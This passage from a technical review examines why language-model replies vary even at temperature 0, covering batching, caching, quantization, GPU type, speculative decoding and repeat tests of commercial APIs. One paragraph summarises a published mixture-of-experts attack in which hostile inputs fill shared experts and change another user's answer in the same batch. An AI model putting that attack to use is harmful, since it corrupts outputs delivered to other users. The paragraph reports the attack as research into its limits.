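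All 1,000 replies shared their first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. They first differed at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The 992 must have split again later, since no reply appeared more than 78 times. When the team switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

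The figure of 80 texts per thousand comes from one prompt on one model, so it may not hold elsewhere. Gond and colleagues tested more prompts, running 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, first one at a time and then at six requests per second. They generated 512 tokens for each. The two replies to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and some matched throughout. After the first difference, most replies differed again almost at once.

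### How far the probabilities move

Fu and colleagues measured the probabilities behind such splits. They ran four open models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, each with 8 to 12 billion parameters (learned weights), on three Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910 accelerator. They placed each of ten test questions in a batch with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other questions, and ran every configuration 50 times. At each step, they recorded the gap between the highest and lowest probability of each of the ten most likely tokens over the 50 runs.

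About 90% of these gaps were below 0.01%, and only about 1% reached 5%. The first figure understates the effect, because roughly 90% of the tokens had average probabilities below 0.1, and many were close to zero, where probabilities hardly move. Probabilities in the middle of the range moved more, and these movements grew with batch size. Results were similar across the four models and four accelerators, and across four versions of Google's Gemma 3 ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

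Batch effects appear small beside sampling noise in Fu and colleagues' measurements, although they conclude that the effect on text will be noticeable at ordinary temperatures too. For example, a token's probability might be about 0.5 and vary over a range of 0.05 between batches, which is near the top of what they observed. The variance of that probability is at most 0.05²/4, or 0.000625, while the variance in whether the model draws the token at T=1 is about 0.25. Batch effects would then account for at most 0.25% of the variance for that token, and far less for most others. They could matter more over a whole reply, but only if one batch shape consistently made one kind of answer more likely.

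Fu and colleagues disagree with He about the cause. They write that the order of computation varies with thread scheduling and memory access, and suggest that larger batches increase variation by increasing competition for memory. Their experiment cannot settle the question because their written procedure does not make clear whether the other questions in the batch changed between the 50 runs. If those questions changed, differences in their lengths could have altered the shape of the computation, which He's explanation requires, even with the number of requests fixed. If the batches were identical, the variation would be evidence for the older explanation.

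### Number formats, batch sizes and GPU counts

Yuan and colleagues tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 12 server configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. At T=0, they repeated the tests in three number formats: BF16, which stores 7 binary digits after the leading digit, FP16, which stores 10, and FP32, which stores 23.

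The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. AIME'24 has 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
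| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The spread of 9.15 points amounts to only about three problems, since each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. The first two models reason at length before they answer, up to 32,768 tokens in this study, so a small numerical difference has many chances to change a token. With the first model, the text differed between at least two configurations for over 90% of MATH500 problems in BF16, but for only 2.2% in FP32.

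One pair of replies shows how a token flips. In the first, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" led by 0.01 percentage points. The gap between the two logits had shrunk from about 0.125 to zero. Neighbouring BF16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step in one logit would be enough to explain the change.

Variation tended to increase with the number of GPUs, and was slightly higher on the A100 than on the L40S. Yuan and colleagues also found more variation at smaller batch sizes, whereas Fu and colleagues found less. But Fu and colleagues measured variation from run to run on fixed hardware, while Yuan and colleagues, in this comparison, measured how much the probabilities changed between GPU counts at a fixed batch size. A customer whose requests all go to identical machines would be closer to Fu and colleagues' case.

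The team also tested ordinary sampling (temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95) and compared average scores across six configurations. The benefit of more precise formats was less clear in this test. With 64 runs per AIME problem, the standard deviation between configurations was at most 0.88 points, and for one of the reasoning models it was larger in FP32 than in BF16. Sampling noise alone could produce spreads of this size. If single answers to a problem had an average variance of 0.1, the mean of 30 × 64 answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

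For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in FP32, however, all six configurations gave exactly the same average over 64 runs, which suggests that the runs shared their seeds. A rounding difference then works much like a change of seed, because once it alters one token, the rest of the reply is effectively a new random draw. A researcher who relies on a fixed seed will notice this, but it adds almost nothing to the variation between replies for a customer who can't fix the seed and already gets a new draw every time.

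FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose storing weights in BF16 and converting each to FP32 just before use. This used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of diverging problems below 3.4%. Greater precision makes flipped tokens rarer, but the order of addition can still depend on the batch.

### From changed text to changed answers

Later work measured how load alone affects answers. Xin and colleagues gave two models the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, a school mathematics test, at T=0. They used SGLang, another open-source serving program, with its standard settings, and sent 8 problems at a time, then 64, then all at once.

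| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a change in the text | 790 (60%) | 484 (37%) |
| Problems with a change in the final answer | 33 (2.5%) | 16 (1.2%) |
| Accuracy with 8 at a time | 93.71% | 94.69% |
| Accuracy with 64 at a time | 93.93% | 94.92% |
| Accuracy with all at once | 94.01% | 94.62% |

Most changes in wording did not change the answer, and among the few answers that did change, roughly as many became right as became wrong. Accuracy differed by 0.3 points between loads, well within the statistical uncertainty of about 1.3 points, and did not fall steadily as the load rose. For these models, rounding differences made replies less repeatable but not detectably worse. A provider that switched to a cheaper model or number format under heavy traffic could lower quality, but that would be a different serving factor.

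*The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares GSM8K scores across serving programs. At a batch size of 4, Llama 3.1 8B's scores differed by at most 0.22 points across four programs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 74.1% on one program and between 78.4% and 78.6% on the other three. Moving from single requests to batches changed scores only slightly in vLLM and SGLang. The choice of software can therefore matter much more than the batch, and customers usually can't see which software a provider runs.

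### The expert-routing conjecture

In 2023, a different theory circulated that a customer's reply from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could depend on what other customers had sent. The theory concerned mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, or experts. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) explains that when an expert has a limited number of places, tokens assigned to it after it is full can go unprocessed. Tokens from different requests may compete for those places, so one request could affect which tokens in another are processed.

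An August 2023 blog post, summarised in Best of AI's *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE* (2023), proposed this as the reason GPT-4's replies vary at T=0. Its evidence was that GPT-4, and possibly some GPT-3.5 models, varied substantially more than OpenAI's other models. In the OpenAI user forum thread *Why the API output is inconsistent*, a contributor listed expert routing and parallel rounding as the two most plausible theories.

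*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) reports an attack in which hostile inputs changed a model's answer to another input in the same batch by filling the experts that input would have used. The attack succeeded when each expert could hold 20% or 40% of the batch's tokens but failed at 50% and above, so the effect depends on how tightly a provider limits each expert's capacity.

Only OpenAI can inspect GPT-4's servers, so whether expert routing made its replies vary remains unknown. Later experiments showed that replies can vary for other reasons. Llama-3.1-70B has no experts, yet its text changed with server load on more than a third of the problems Xin and colleagues tested. Thinking Machines Lab made the replies of Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has experts, identical by changing the order of addition, without changing the routing rule. GPT-4's greater variation could also have come from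 longer replies, more near-ties or more GPUs.

The distinction still matters for anyone who wants repeatable replies, because batch-invariant kernels keep rounding consistent across batch sizes but cannot help if a token is skipped because an expert is full. Xin and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to models in which a request's output depends mathematically only on its own input.

### Deterministic modes and what they cost

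Both vLLM and SGLang now offer a mode that makes replies independent of the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced SGLang's version within weeks of He's article. In one test, 50 trials in normal mode at varying batch sizes gave up to 18 different outputs for a single prompt, and the deterministic mode gave one.

According to the documentation page *Deterministic Inference*, SGLang's deterministic mode is off by default, covers some mixture-of-experts models, and also works above temperature 0, where each request can have its own seed. SGLang promises the same reply whenever the seed is the same. But Xin and colleagues found that seeded replies changed in all 20 tests where another request in the batch was greedy or used top-p. The replies stayed the same when every request in the batch used plain temperature sampling.

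vLLM's mode was still in beta in November 2026. It supports Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware, and the developers have verified it on more than a dozen families of open models. Their task list, vLLM's *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025), still includes support for speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation by drafting several tokens and then checking them together.

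The modes are slower because a kernel must add numbers in the same order at every batch size. In the example with two processors, always splitting the sum adds a needless step when four requests arrive, and never splitting it leaves a processor idle when only one request arrives. Gond and colleagues found that He's batch-invariant matrix multiplication reached 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for the standard kernel. Measurements of whole systems vary widely. *BlockLock* (2026), which reports one of the most recent, compares vLLM's two modes on small batches.

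| Source | Model and hardware | Deterministic method | Time relative to standard mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025 | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | Modified vLLM | 1.6 times |
| LMSYS, September 2025 | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | SGLang | 1.34 times on average |
| Zhao and colleagues, August 2026 | Batch of 32 requests | Batch-invariant kernels | 4.6 times per generation step |
| *BlockLock*, November 2026 | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B | vLLM | More than 2 times |
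| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | Llama-3.1-8B, one GPU | SGLang | 1.39 to 1.49 times |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | Two larger models, four GPUs | SGLang | 1.59 to 6.34 times per token |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | Two larger models, four GPUs | vLLM | 2.83 to 10.3 times per token |

The slowdown has been fairly modest for a small model on one GPU, and the large slowdowns come from bigger models on several GPUs. Some of the extreme values include waiting time as well as computing time, because the slower mode couldn't keep up with the requests and a queue built up.

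Faster methods appeared during 2026. *BlockLock* describes keeping the standard kernels and fixing the batch shape, which added 5.4% to 6.9% to vLLM's running time. Zhao and colleagues' version took 32.6 milliseconds per step, compared with 19.4 for standard serving and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels. Gond and colleagues generate tokens at full speed. For requests that need to be repeatable, they then recheck the tokens in batches of fixed shape and redo any that differ. Xin and colleagues keep fast kernels that are already batch-invariant and fix the few settings that let the batch affect which kernel is chosen. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard serving.

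All these guarantees hold only for a fixed installation. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes to the hardware, kernel version, number format and number of GPUs sharing a model, any of which can alter the arithmetic. A provider could run a fully batch-invariant server and still return different replies after a routine upgrade, or from two data centres with different GPUs.

### What remains hidden at commercial providers

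None of these experiments ran on the servers behind OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's own models. The researchers could not observe those companies' batch sizes, kernels, number formats or rules for handling full experts. Most of the models they tested were also far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Fu and colleagues used a single GPU and expected their results to give a lower bound on the variation, because communication between GPUs can add more.

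The overhead of the standard deterministic modes gives providers a reason not to use them, and Gond and colleagues suggest it may explain why deterministic serving is largely confined to debugging and verification. The lower-overhead methods of 2026 weaken that reason, and a provider could adopt one without telling its customers. Different replies at T=0 would not prove that a provider's kernels depend on the batch, because replies can also differ when requests reach different machines or software versions.

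## Caches, quantization and hardware: further serving factors measured in isolation

A server that handles one request at a time has no batch effects, but its replies can still depend on what it computed earlier. Most serving programs keep a prefix cache by default, and reusing stored results changes the arithmetic slightly. Quantization, the type of GPU and speculative decoding also change the arithmetic.

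### Why reused results differ from recomputed ones

For every token, a model's attention layers compute two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which later tokens use. A token's key and value depend only on the text up to that point, so if a new request opens with the same 3,000 tokens as an earlier one, the server can reuse the stored keys and values and process only the rest.

In exact arithmetic, reusing cached keys and values would give the same result as recomputing them. On a GPU, however, the number of tokens in a pass affects which kernel runs and the order in which it adds numbers. Suppose an application receives a 200-token reply, then sends the whole conversation back with a 50-token question. With the cache, the server reuses the keys and values it computed one token at a time while writing the reply. Without it, the server recomputes them for those 200 tokens together with the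 rest of the conversation. The two sets of keys and values differ slightly, and they affect every later token.

Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, showed that differences in the numbers stored in a model's KV cache can change its reply. Lorup paused a 14-billion-parameter model partway through its answers to 200 graduate-level science questions, then continued each answer both from the live cache and from one recomputed from the same tokens. In BF16, the two continuations differed for 166 of the 200 questions, although repeats of each method matched exactly. Swapping the caches also swapped the continuations in all 24 differing cases tested, and in all 43 tested on a later version of the model. In FP32, no continuations differed.

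### Eighty tool-use episodes

*Same Request, Different Answer* (Patodiya, 2026) measured the effect on agents, which are models that work through a task by calling tools. An agent resends the whole conversation so far at every step, so most of each request is a repeat. Patodiya used 80 multi-turn episodes from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use, with about ten requests in each. The servers ran vLLM or llama.cpp, another open-source serving program. The llama.cpp runs used weights in four formats, from 16 bits down to three. Patodiya sent requests one at a time, at T=0 with a fixed seed.

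Patodiya first ran all 80 episodes twice with the prefix cache off, for each of ten combinations of model, program and weight format. None of the 800 repeated episodes differed in any token or log probability, so nothing else on these servers was causing variation.

Turning the cache on changed the agent's path in 36.2% of episodes for Qwen2.5-7B at 16 bits on llama.cpp, and in 75.0% at four bits. On vLLM, it changed the path in 62.5% of episodes for one 16-bit model and 53.8% for another. The paths typically diverged within the first few requests. One changed token can alter a tool call, which alters the tool's result and everything the agent does next.

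These figures came from one order of episodes. Patodiya then tested Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp with ten random orders, and separately with single mathematics questions:

| Weights | Episodes changed, original run | Episodes changed, average of ten orders | Single questions changed, out of 100 | Median change in the gap between the top two logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 36.2% | 37.4% | 2 | 0.028 |
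| 8-bit | 61.3% | 59.5% | 43 | 0.10 |
| 4-bit | 75.0% | 82.5% | 43 | 0.16 |
| 3-bit | 77.5% | 77.1% | 60 | 0.14 |

At 16 bits, the cache rarely changes a single reply, but an episode includes about ten requests. In a larger set of 200 questions, the cache changed 3.5% of the replies. At that rate, ten independent requests would produce at least one changed reply 30% of the time, not far below the 37% that Patodiya measured.

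### Tracing the cause to cache state

Runs with the cache on also differed from each other in 8.8% to 77.5% of episodes. Three further experiments, all using the four-bit Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp, traced this apparent randomness to results left over from earlier requests.

Besides the prefix cache, llama.cpp by default keeps a second store of whole earlier conversations and searches it for the closest match to each new request. When Patodiya switched off only this second store, the number of episodes that changed in a repeat run fell from 31 of 80 to one. The first episode still changed because it started with an empty cache in one run and with data left over from earlier requests in the other.

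Another experiment inserted a complete run with the prefix cache off between two runs with it on. This raised the share of changed episodes from 38.8% to 77.5% when the second store was active, but the share stayed at 1.2% when that store was disabled. The order of the runs therefore seemed to matter only because of what the server had stored.

In the remaining experiment, Patodiya put the cache into a known state before each measurement and sent each mathematics question four times, twice with recomputation and twice with the cache. Replies were identical within each method but differed between the two methods on 14 of 40 questions. The single-question results in the table come from repeating this test in all four weight formats, and replies were again identical within each method.

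vLLM has no second store, but there too the cache carried results from one run into the next. Repeat runs matched in all 80 episodes when each began on a fresh server. When they shared a server, between 7 and 22 episodes changed.

Batching can make requests that arrive together affect one another, but on Patodiya's servers, which never batched, earlier requests still changed later replies. The server was deterministic given the request and the contents of the cache, but a customer controls only the request. On a shared endpoint, other customers' traffic might also determine which results stay in the cache, though Patodiya did not test this. Even in a simple repeat test, the server may compute the first request in full and reuse the stored prefix for the others.

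Providers have a strong reason to keep prefix caches, which make requests faster. In Patodiya's speed test, the average request took 0.290 seconds with both stores, 0.305 with only the prefix cache and 0.871 with neither. Disabling the second store added an average of 0.015 seconds per request, but it removed only the differences between repeat runs. Making cached and recomputed replies match requires turning off the prefix cache or using kernels that give the same result either way. SGLang's deterministic mode supports its prefix cache with two of its three attention implementations.

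### Changed answers, same average accuracy

The agents succeeded in only 1.2% to 18.8% of episodes, too few to show whether caching affected quality. Patodiya therefore tested caching on GSM8K, where the models answered about 90% of questions correctly. Across 1,300 comparisons, using the cache turned 13 wrong answers right and 7 right answers wrong. The net gain of 0.46 percentage points (95% interval −0.15 to 1.15) was not a detectable change in average accuracy. Lorup found the same pattern. In BF16, 20 of the 200 answers changed between right and wrong, but the total correct was 93 with the live cache and 95 with the recomputed one.

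Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, instead reported a consistent direction. In eight of nine conditions, accuracy was higher when the model used a cache than when it recomputed the whole text at every token. But accuracy never exceeded 7%, and the 128-token limit may have cut off many solutions. The differences also look too large for rounding alone. In one model, the internal states from the two methods were almost unrelated after a single layer, whereas Lorup's BF16 caches differed by about 1%. Some other difference between the methods may have contributed, although the changed tokens disappeared in FP32. Patodiya's and Lorup's evidence is stronger because both checked that each method reproduced its own results.

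### Quantization as an amplifier and as a change of model

Quantization could make cache effects more common by creating more near-ties or by enlarging the shifts in the logits. Patodiya found little increase in near-ties. In every format, about 0.6% of tokens had top logits within 0.1 of each other. The shifts grew much more, as the last column of the table shows.

To find out why, Patodiya expanded the four-bit weights back to 16 bits, keeping their rounded values, and ran them on the ordinary 16-bit kernels. The cache then changed 33.4% of episodes, compared with 81.9% for the four-bit version on the same orders. Most of the amplification therefore came from llama.cpp's arithmetic for quantized weights, which also rounds intermediate numbers to eight bits. Other serving programs may not amplify the effect in the same way.

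The same test shows that quantization also changes the model. With the cache off, the expanded model still took a different path from the original 16-bit model in 77 of 80 episodes. No cache setting can undo this, because the weights are different.

The change also affects ordinary sampling. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) compares how often compression changes the top token with how much it shifts the probabilities at T=1. It measures the shift by total variation, the share of sampled tokens that would differ between the two models if their random draws were matched to minimize differences. The median ratio between the two measures was 1.07, so compression that changes 5% of top tokens would typically change about 5% of sampled tokens under that matching.

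Quantizing a model does not necessarily make it much worse. With the cache off, Patodiya's 16-, eight-, four- and three-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B answered 183, 184, 180 and 178 of 200 mathematics questions correctly. These differences could be due to chance, but the test was too small to rule out a loss of a few points. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, warns that the effects of quantization vary with the task and the software, so one mathematics test cannot show that a quantized model is equally good at everything.

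### Different GPUs

The type of GPU can also change a reply. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three open models on Nvidia's A100, L40S and H100 with identical software, greedy decoding and BF16. At least one GPU's text differed from another's on 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test. On a single GPU, runs with different seeds disagreed in 0% to 25% of comparisons. Seeds should have no effect under greedy decoding, and the researchers attribute these differences to changes in the batch. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because three GPUs give a problem more chances to differ than two runs do.

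The same request can get different replies on different GPUs partly because Nvidia's software chooses different kernels for them. The GPUs' tensor cores, special circuits for multiplying matrices, also round intermediate sums in undocumented ways that vary between generations.

Cooper and colleagues predict how often replies will diverge from two quantities. Let g be the gap between the top two logits and Δ the amount by which a change of GPU shifts that gap. A greedy token changes only if the shift is larger than the gap and in the right direction, so the chance per token and the chance for a reply of L tokens are

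$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\big[P(g < |\Delta|)\big], \qquad P(\text{reply diverges}) = 1-(1-p)^L$$

In BF16, the median shift was 0.063. About 1% of tokens had a gap below 0.1, and for smaller gaps the share fell roughly in proportion. With these round numbers, the chance of a change at each token is about 0.003, and about 61% of 300-token replies would diverge. That chance falls in proportion to the shift but never reaches zero. In FP32, where the shift was around 0.00002, about 0.03% of replies would diverge. The median ratio of predicted to measured rates was 1.5.

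Yuan and colleagues converted BF16 weights to FP32 before use, but outputs still differed between GPUs in up to 0.51% of problems. Cooper and colleagues' ReproFuse also computes in FP32, but it avoids tensor cores and fixes the order of addition for every GPU. Across 12 combinations of model and test, only one problem still gave different text, and its final answer was the same. The difference came from an attention kernel on the H100 that ReproFuse does not control. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as Yuan and colleagues' method, but that comparison does not show its speed relative to ordinary BF16 serving.

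The researchers also found that a change of date in the prompt could look like a hardware effect. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so when tests ran past midnight, the GPUs received different prompts. This alone produced apparent differences of up to 37.6% between GPUs, which disappeared when the researchers used the same date in every prompt.

### Speculative decoding

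In speculative decoding, a small model or a lookup in earlier text proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Under greedy decoding, the software keeps the proposed tokens until one differs from the large model's top choice, then uses that top choice instead. In exact arithmetic, the reply would be identical to one from the large model alone, but on a GPU, checking several tokens together can change the rounding.

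Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, tested Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, in BF16 with one request at a time. Checking four drafted tokens per pass changed 90 of 150 replies within 128 tokens, while rerunning ordinary decoding changed none of 60.

The number format strongly affects how often speculative decoding gives the same reply as ordinary decoding. Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets (2026), in *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference*, tested a system in which one model both drafts and checks. Over 1,190 prompts, its replies matched ordinary decoding 45% of the time in BF16, 87% in FP16 and 100% in FP32. The speculative system was not systematically worse on standard tasks. In BF16, 88% of English grammar corrections matched, but only 11% of English poems did. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) reports a match for 94.0% of 2,700 replies in FP16.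 When a prompt's reply diverged, it did so at the same token whichever drafting method was used, which suggests that the checking pass caused the divergence, not the drafts.

Speculative decoding also leaves rounding differences in the stored keys and values. Khan and Kumar R recomputed doubtful tokens one at a time, but 58 of 100 replies still differed from those of ordinary decoding, compared with 61 without this step. The recomputation still read keys and values stored by the multi-token passes. Rebuilding them one token at a time removed every difference but required 7.2 model passes per token, compared with one for ordinary decoding. Giving every pass the same width, with or without drafts, took less computation and stopped drafting from affecting replies, but 66 of 100 still differed from those of one-token decoding.

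At T=1, *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) compares about 9,200 tokens sampled with speculation to as many sampled without it, and finds no detectable difference in how often each token appeared. The test is coarse because it ignores the order of the tokens.

### Which factors can lower average quality

Prefix caching, a change of GPU and exact speculative checking change only the rounding, not the model's weights. They therefore matter mainly when the top two candidates for the next token are nearly tied. In Khan and Kumar R's tests of speculation, padding and batching, the top two logits were never more than 0.375 apart at the first changed token, while the median gap over all tokens was 3.12. Patodiya and Lorup's evidence suggests that such changes help about as often as they hurt.

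Like batch effects, they contribute little to the variation in ordinary sampling. A shift of 0.16 in the logit gap, the median for Patodiya's four-bit model, moves a probability of 0.50 to about 0.54. If half of all calls used the cache, that shift would account for less than 0.2% of the variance in whether the model draws that token.

Changes to the weights, the precision of the checking pass or the software's settings can shift the average result. *SpecPilot* (2026) warns that a low-precision checking pass can alter tokens even when the top candidates are not close. *The Silent Hyperparameter* found a 16.6-point spread in one reasoning model's GSM8K scores across five serving programs, which Verma attributes partly to default settings and partly to numerical drift. Patodiya cites a vLLM bug report in which accuracy fell from about 78% to 60% when prefix caching interacted with recomputation.

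The boundary is less sharp for quantized arithmetic. In Patodiya's four-bit model, the cache changed 20 of 246 tokens whose top two logits were between 0.3 and 1 apart, and 4 of 629 with gaps between 1 and 3. Someone with access to the server can still test for a change of model by running both versions in FP32, which almost eliminates rounding differences but preserves differences in the weights. *SpecPilot* points out that comparing only the final text rejects systems that differ only at near-ties, while comparing only task accuracy can miss faulty systems.

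## Repeated identical requests to commercial APIs

Customers of a commercial API cannot hold the batch, cache or GPU constant. They can only send the same request many times and change the temperature or seed. At T=0, the random draw should play no part, so differences between replies point to a serving factor. Even a tiny shift in the logits can change the chosen token at this setting. Researchers have run such tests since 2023.

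### ChatGPT's code and eight benchmark tasks

In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sent each of 829 programming problems to OpenAI's API five times. Their main results come from gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, a snapshot released in January 2024, after the first version of the paper. They kept top-p at 1. For each problem, they ran the five programs on the same tests and compared the outputs, so differences in layout or variable names did not count. The table shows the share of problems for which no test gave the same output in all five programs.

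| Collection | Problems | T = 0 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 165 | 43.6% | 75.8% |
| APPS | 500 | 27.4% | 51.0% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 18.3% | 47.6% |

This is a strict measure, because a single differing program out of five can prevent agreement. Compared in pairs, the CodeContests programs agreed on 59% of test outputs at T=0 and 27% at T=1. Their average quality hardly depended on temperature, with 15% of tests passed at T=0 and 16% at T=1. Ouyang and colleagues also read 76 recent papers on code generation with language models and found that only 21% accounted for this kind of variation.

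In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tried to remove every deliberate source of randomness by setting T=0, top-p=1 and a fixed seed. They ran eight multiple-choice tasks ten times through APIs on five models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3, and Mixtral-8x7B. Each task had between 100 and 282 questions and was run both with and without worked examples in the prompt, for a total of about 166,000 calls. On some tasks, the best of the ten runs scored 5 to 15 percentage points above the worst.

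They also measured agreement in two ways. One is the share of questions for which all ten replies were identical character for character. The other is the share for which all ten gave the same answer once software had extracted it from the text. These are some of the results with worked examples in the prompt:

| Task | GPT-4o, same text | GPT-4o, same answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo, same text | GPT-3.5 Turbo, same answer |
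|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 46.0% | 99.6% | 46.0% | 96.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.8% | 99.6% | 34.8% | 84.4% |
| Joke versions of film and band names | 0% | 95.2% | 5.6% | 66.0% |
| European history | 9.1% | 81.2% | 70.9% | 94.5% |
| Professional accounting | 4.6% | 66.7% | 76.6% | 91.1% |
| College mathematics | 0% | 50.0% | 76.0% | 89.0% |

On the joke-names task, GPT-4o never repeated a reply word for word, but it almost always chose the same option. On college mathematics, both the wording and the answers changed. Across models and tasks, agreement between repeated requests was lower where replies were longer.

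The paper's abstract reports a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst possible performance. This gap is between two composite scores built from ten runs, and no two individual runs were that far apart. The "best" score counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and the "worst" score only if all ten did. For Mixtral in college mathematics, these composites were 75% and 3%.

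Even the real spread of up to 15 points could arise if the model were equally good on every run. GPT-4o answered 44 of the 100 college mathematics questions correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. If each of those answers were an independent coin toss, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, and the best and worst of ten runs would differ by about 10 points on average.

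Atil and colleagues reported a sign of a less simple pattern in 20 further runs of GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, where a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected a normal distribution of scores with a p-value below one in a billion. That figure is doubtful because the test cannot give so small a p-value when it compares 20 scores with a normal curve that has their own mean and spread. The researchers probably compared the raw scores with a standard normal curve, which is centred on zero.

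Atil and colleagues wrote that they could only speculate about the cause of the variation because they did not control the servers. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, the results were deterministic. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) likewise reports that a local model reproduces its output exactly when it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed. Both findings suggest that the variation comes from how a provider serves the model rather than from the model itself. But a hosted service differs from a simple local setup in batching, caching and hardware all at once, so the comparison cannot show which of these matters.

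### Counting distinct replies

Later studies tested newer models with open-ended requests. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson sent each prompt 20 or 30 times to gpt-4o-mini through OpenAI's API, in May and June 2025, and to Llama 3.1 8B on a local GPU, with top-p set to 1 and replies limited to 512 tokens. The study's main figures at T=0, 24% for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for Llama, are the number of distinct texts divided by the number of runs, not the share of replies that differed from the usual one. A figure of 24% corresponds to about five to seven different texts per prompt, and a perfectly repeatable model would score 3% to 5% rather than zero.

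At T=0.7 the figure was 98.7% for both models. When Nicholson replaced words with synonyms or rephrased the request, gpt-4o-mini's figure at T=0 rose from 24% to 57%.

The local model makes a poor baseline, though. It ran with a batch size of 1 and, according to the paper, with fixed seeds, so it should have given identical replies at each temperature. Yet nearly every reply at T=0.7 was new. The seed may not have been reset before each call, but replies also varied at T=0, where the seed has no effect. Something else on the local server must have varied, so the gap between 24% and 9% does not reliably measure how much variation a commercial API adds.

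*Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) reports a larger range among hosted models. Three models each wrote 20 exercise plans for each of six scenarios at temperature 0. In 120 calls per model, GPT-4.1 produced 120 different texts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 84, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 33.

Fu and colleagues concluded from their measurements that differences between models in benchmark results are more likely to come from reply length, and from how often a model's probabilities lie in the middle of the range, than from different amounts of numerical variation. A model that writes long plans with many near-ties between possible next tokens would change its text more often than a terse one on the same hardware, so these results should not be read as a ranking of the companies' servers.

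### Holding the seed fixed

A fixed seed makes it possible to look for serving factors above T=0, if the service honours it. The German consulting and software-testing company trendig tried this in October 2026 and described the result in the blog post *Ich habe versucht, ein Sprachmodell dazu zu bringen, sich zu wiederholen* ("I tried to get a language model to repeat itself"). The tester asked the April 14, 2025 snapshot of gpt-4.1-mini for three one-sentence reasons why an unreliable software test might pass on a second try. Of the 900 calls in the test, 600 compared two temperatures and three ways of setting the seed, with 100 calls for each combination. The tester sent the calls one after another so that they could not share a batch. The table gives the number of distinct replies per 100 calls.

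| | No seed | Same seed every time | New seed every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 27 | 30 | 27 |
| T = 1 | 100 | 26 | 100 |

At T=1, the seed cut the number of distinct replies from 100 to 26, so the provider was clearly using it. The remaining differences must have come from serving factors. They were still common. The most frequent reply appeared only 13 times, so fewer than 13% of pairs matched.

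The counts at T=0 and at T=1 with a fixed seed are almost the same. This fits the earlier result for compressed models, where a change in the probabilities altered about as many sampled tokens as top tokens when the random draws were matched. Without a fixed seed, all 100 replies at T=1 are different anyway, so that count can't be used to detect serving factors.

This company blog post covers one short prompt and one small model, so its numbers are not a good guide to other requests. Its design is better than that of many longer papers because it includes a check that the seed works.

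Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*. They asked Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, through OpenRouter, to write a program that simulates a small world of stacked blocks. They then compared each program with the true rules in all 423,360 combinations of state and action. When they replayed one byte-identical request 50 times with a fixed seed, 18 of the programs (36%) were exactly right. With varying seeds, 14 of 25 (56%) were.

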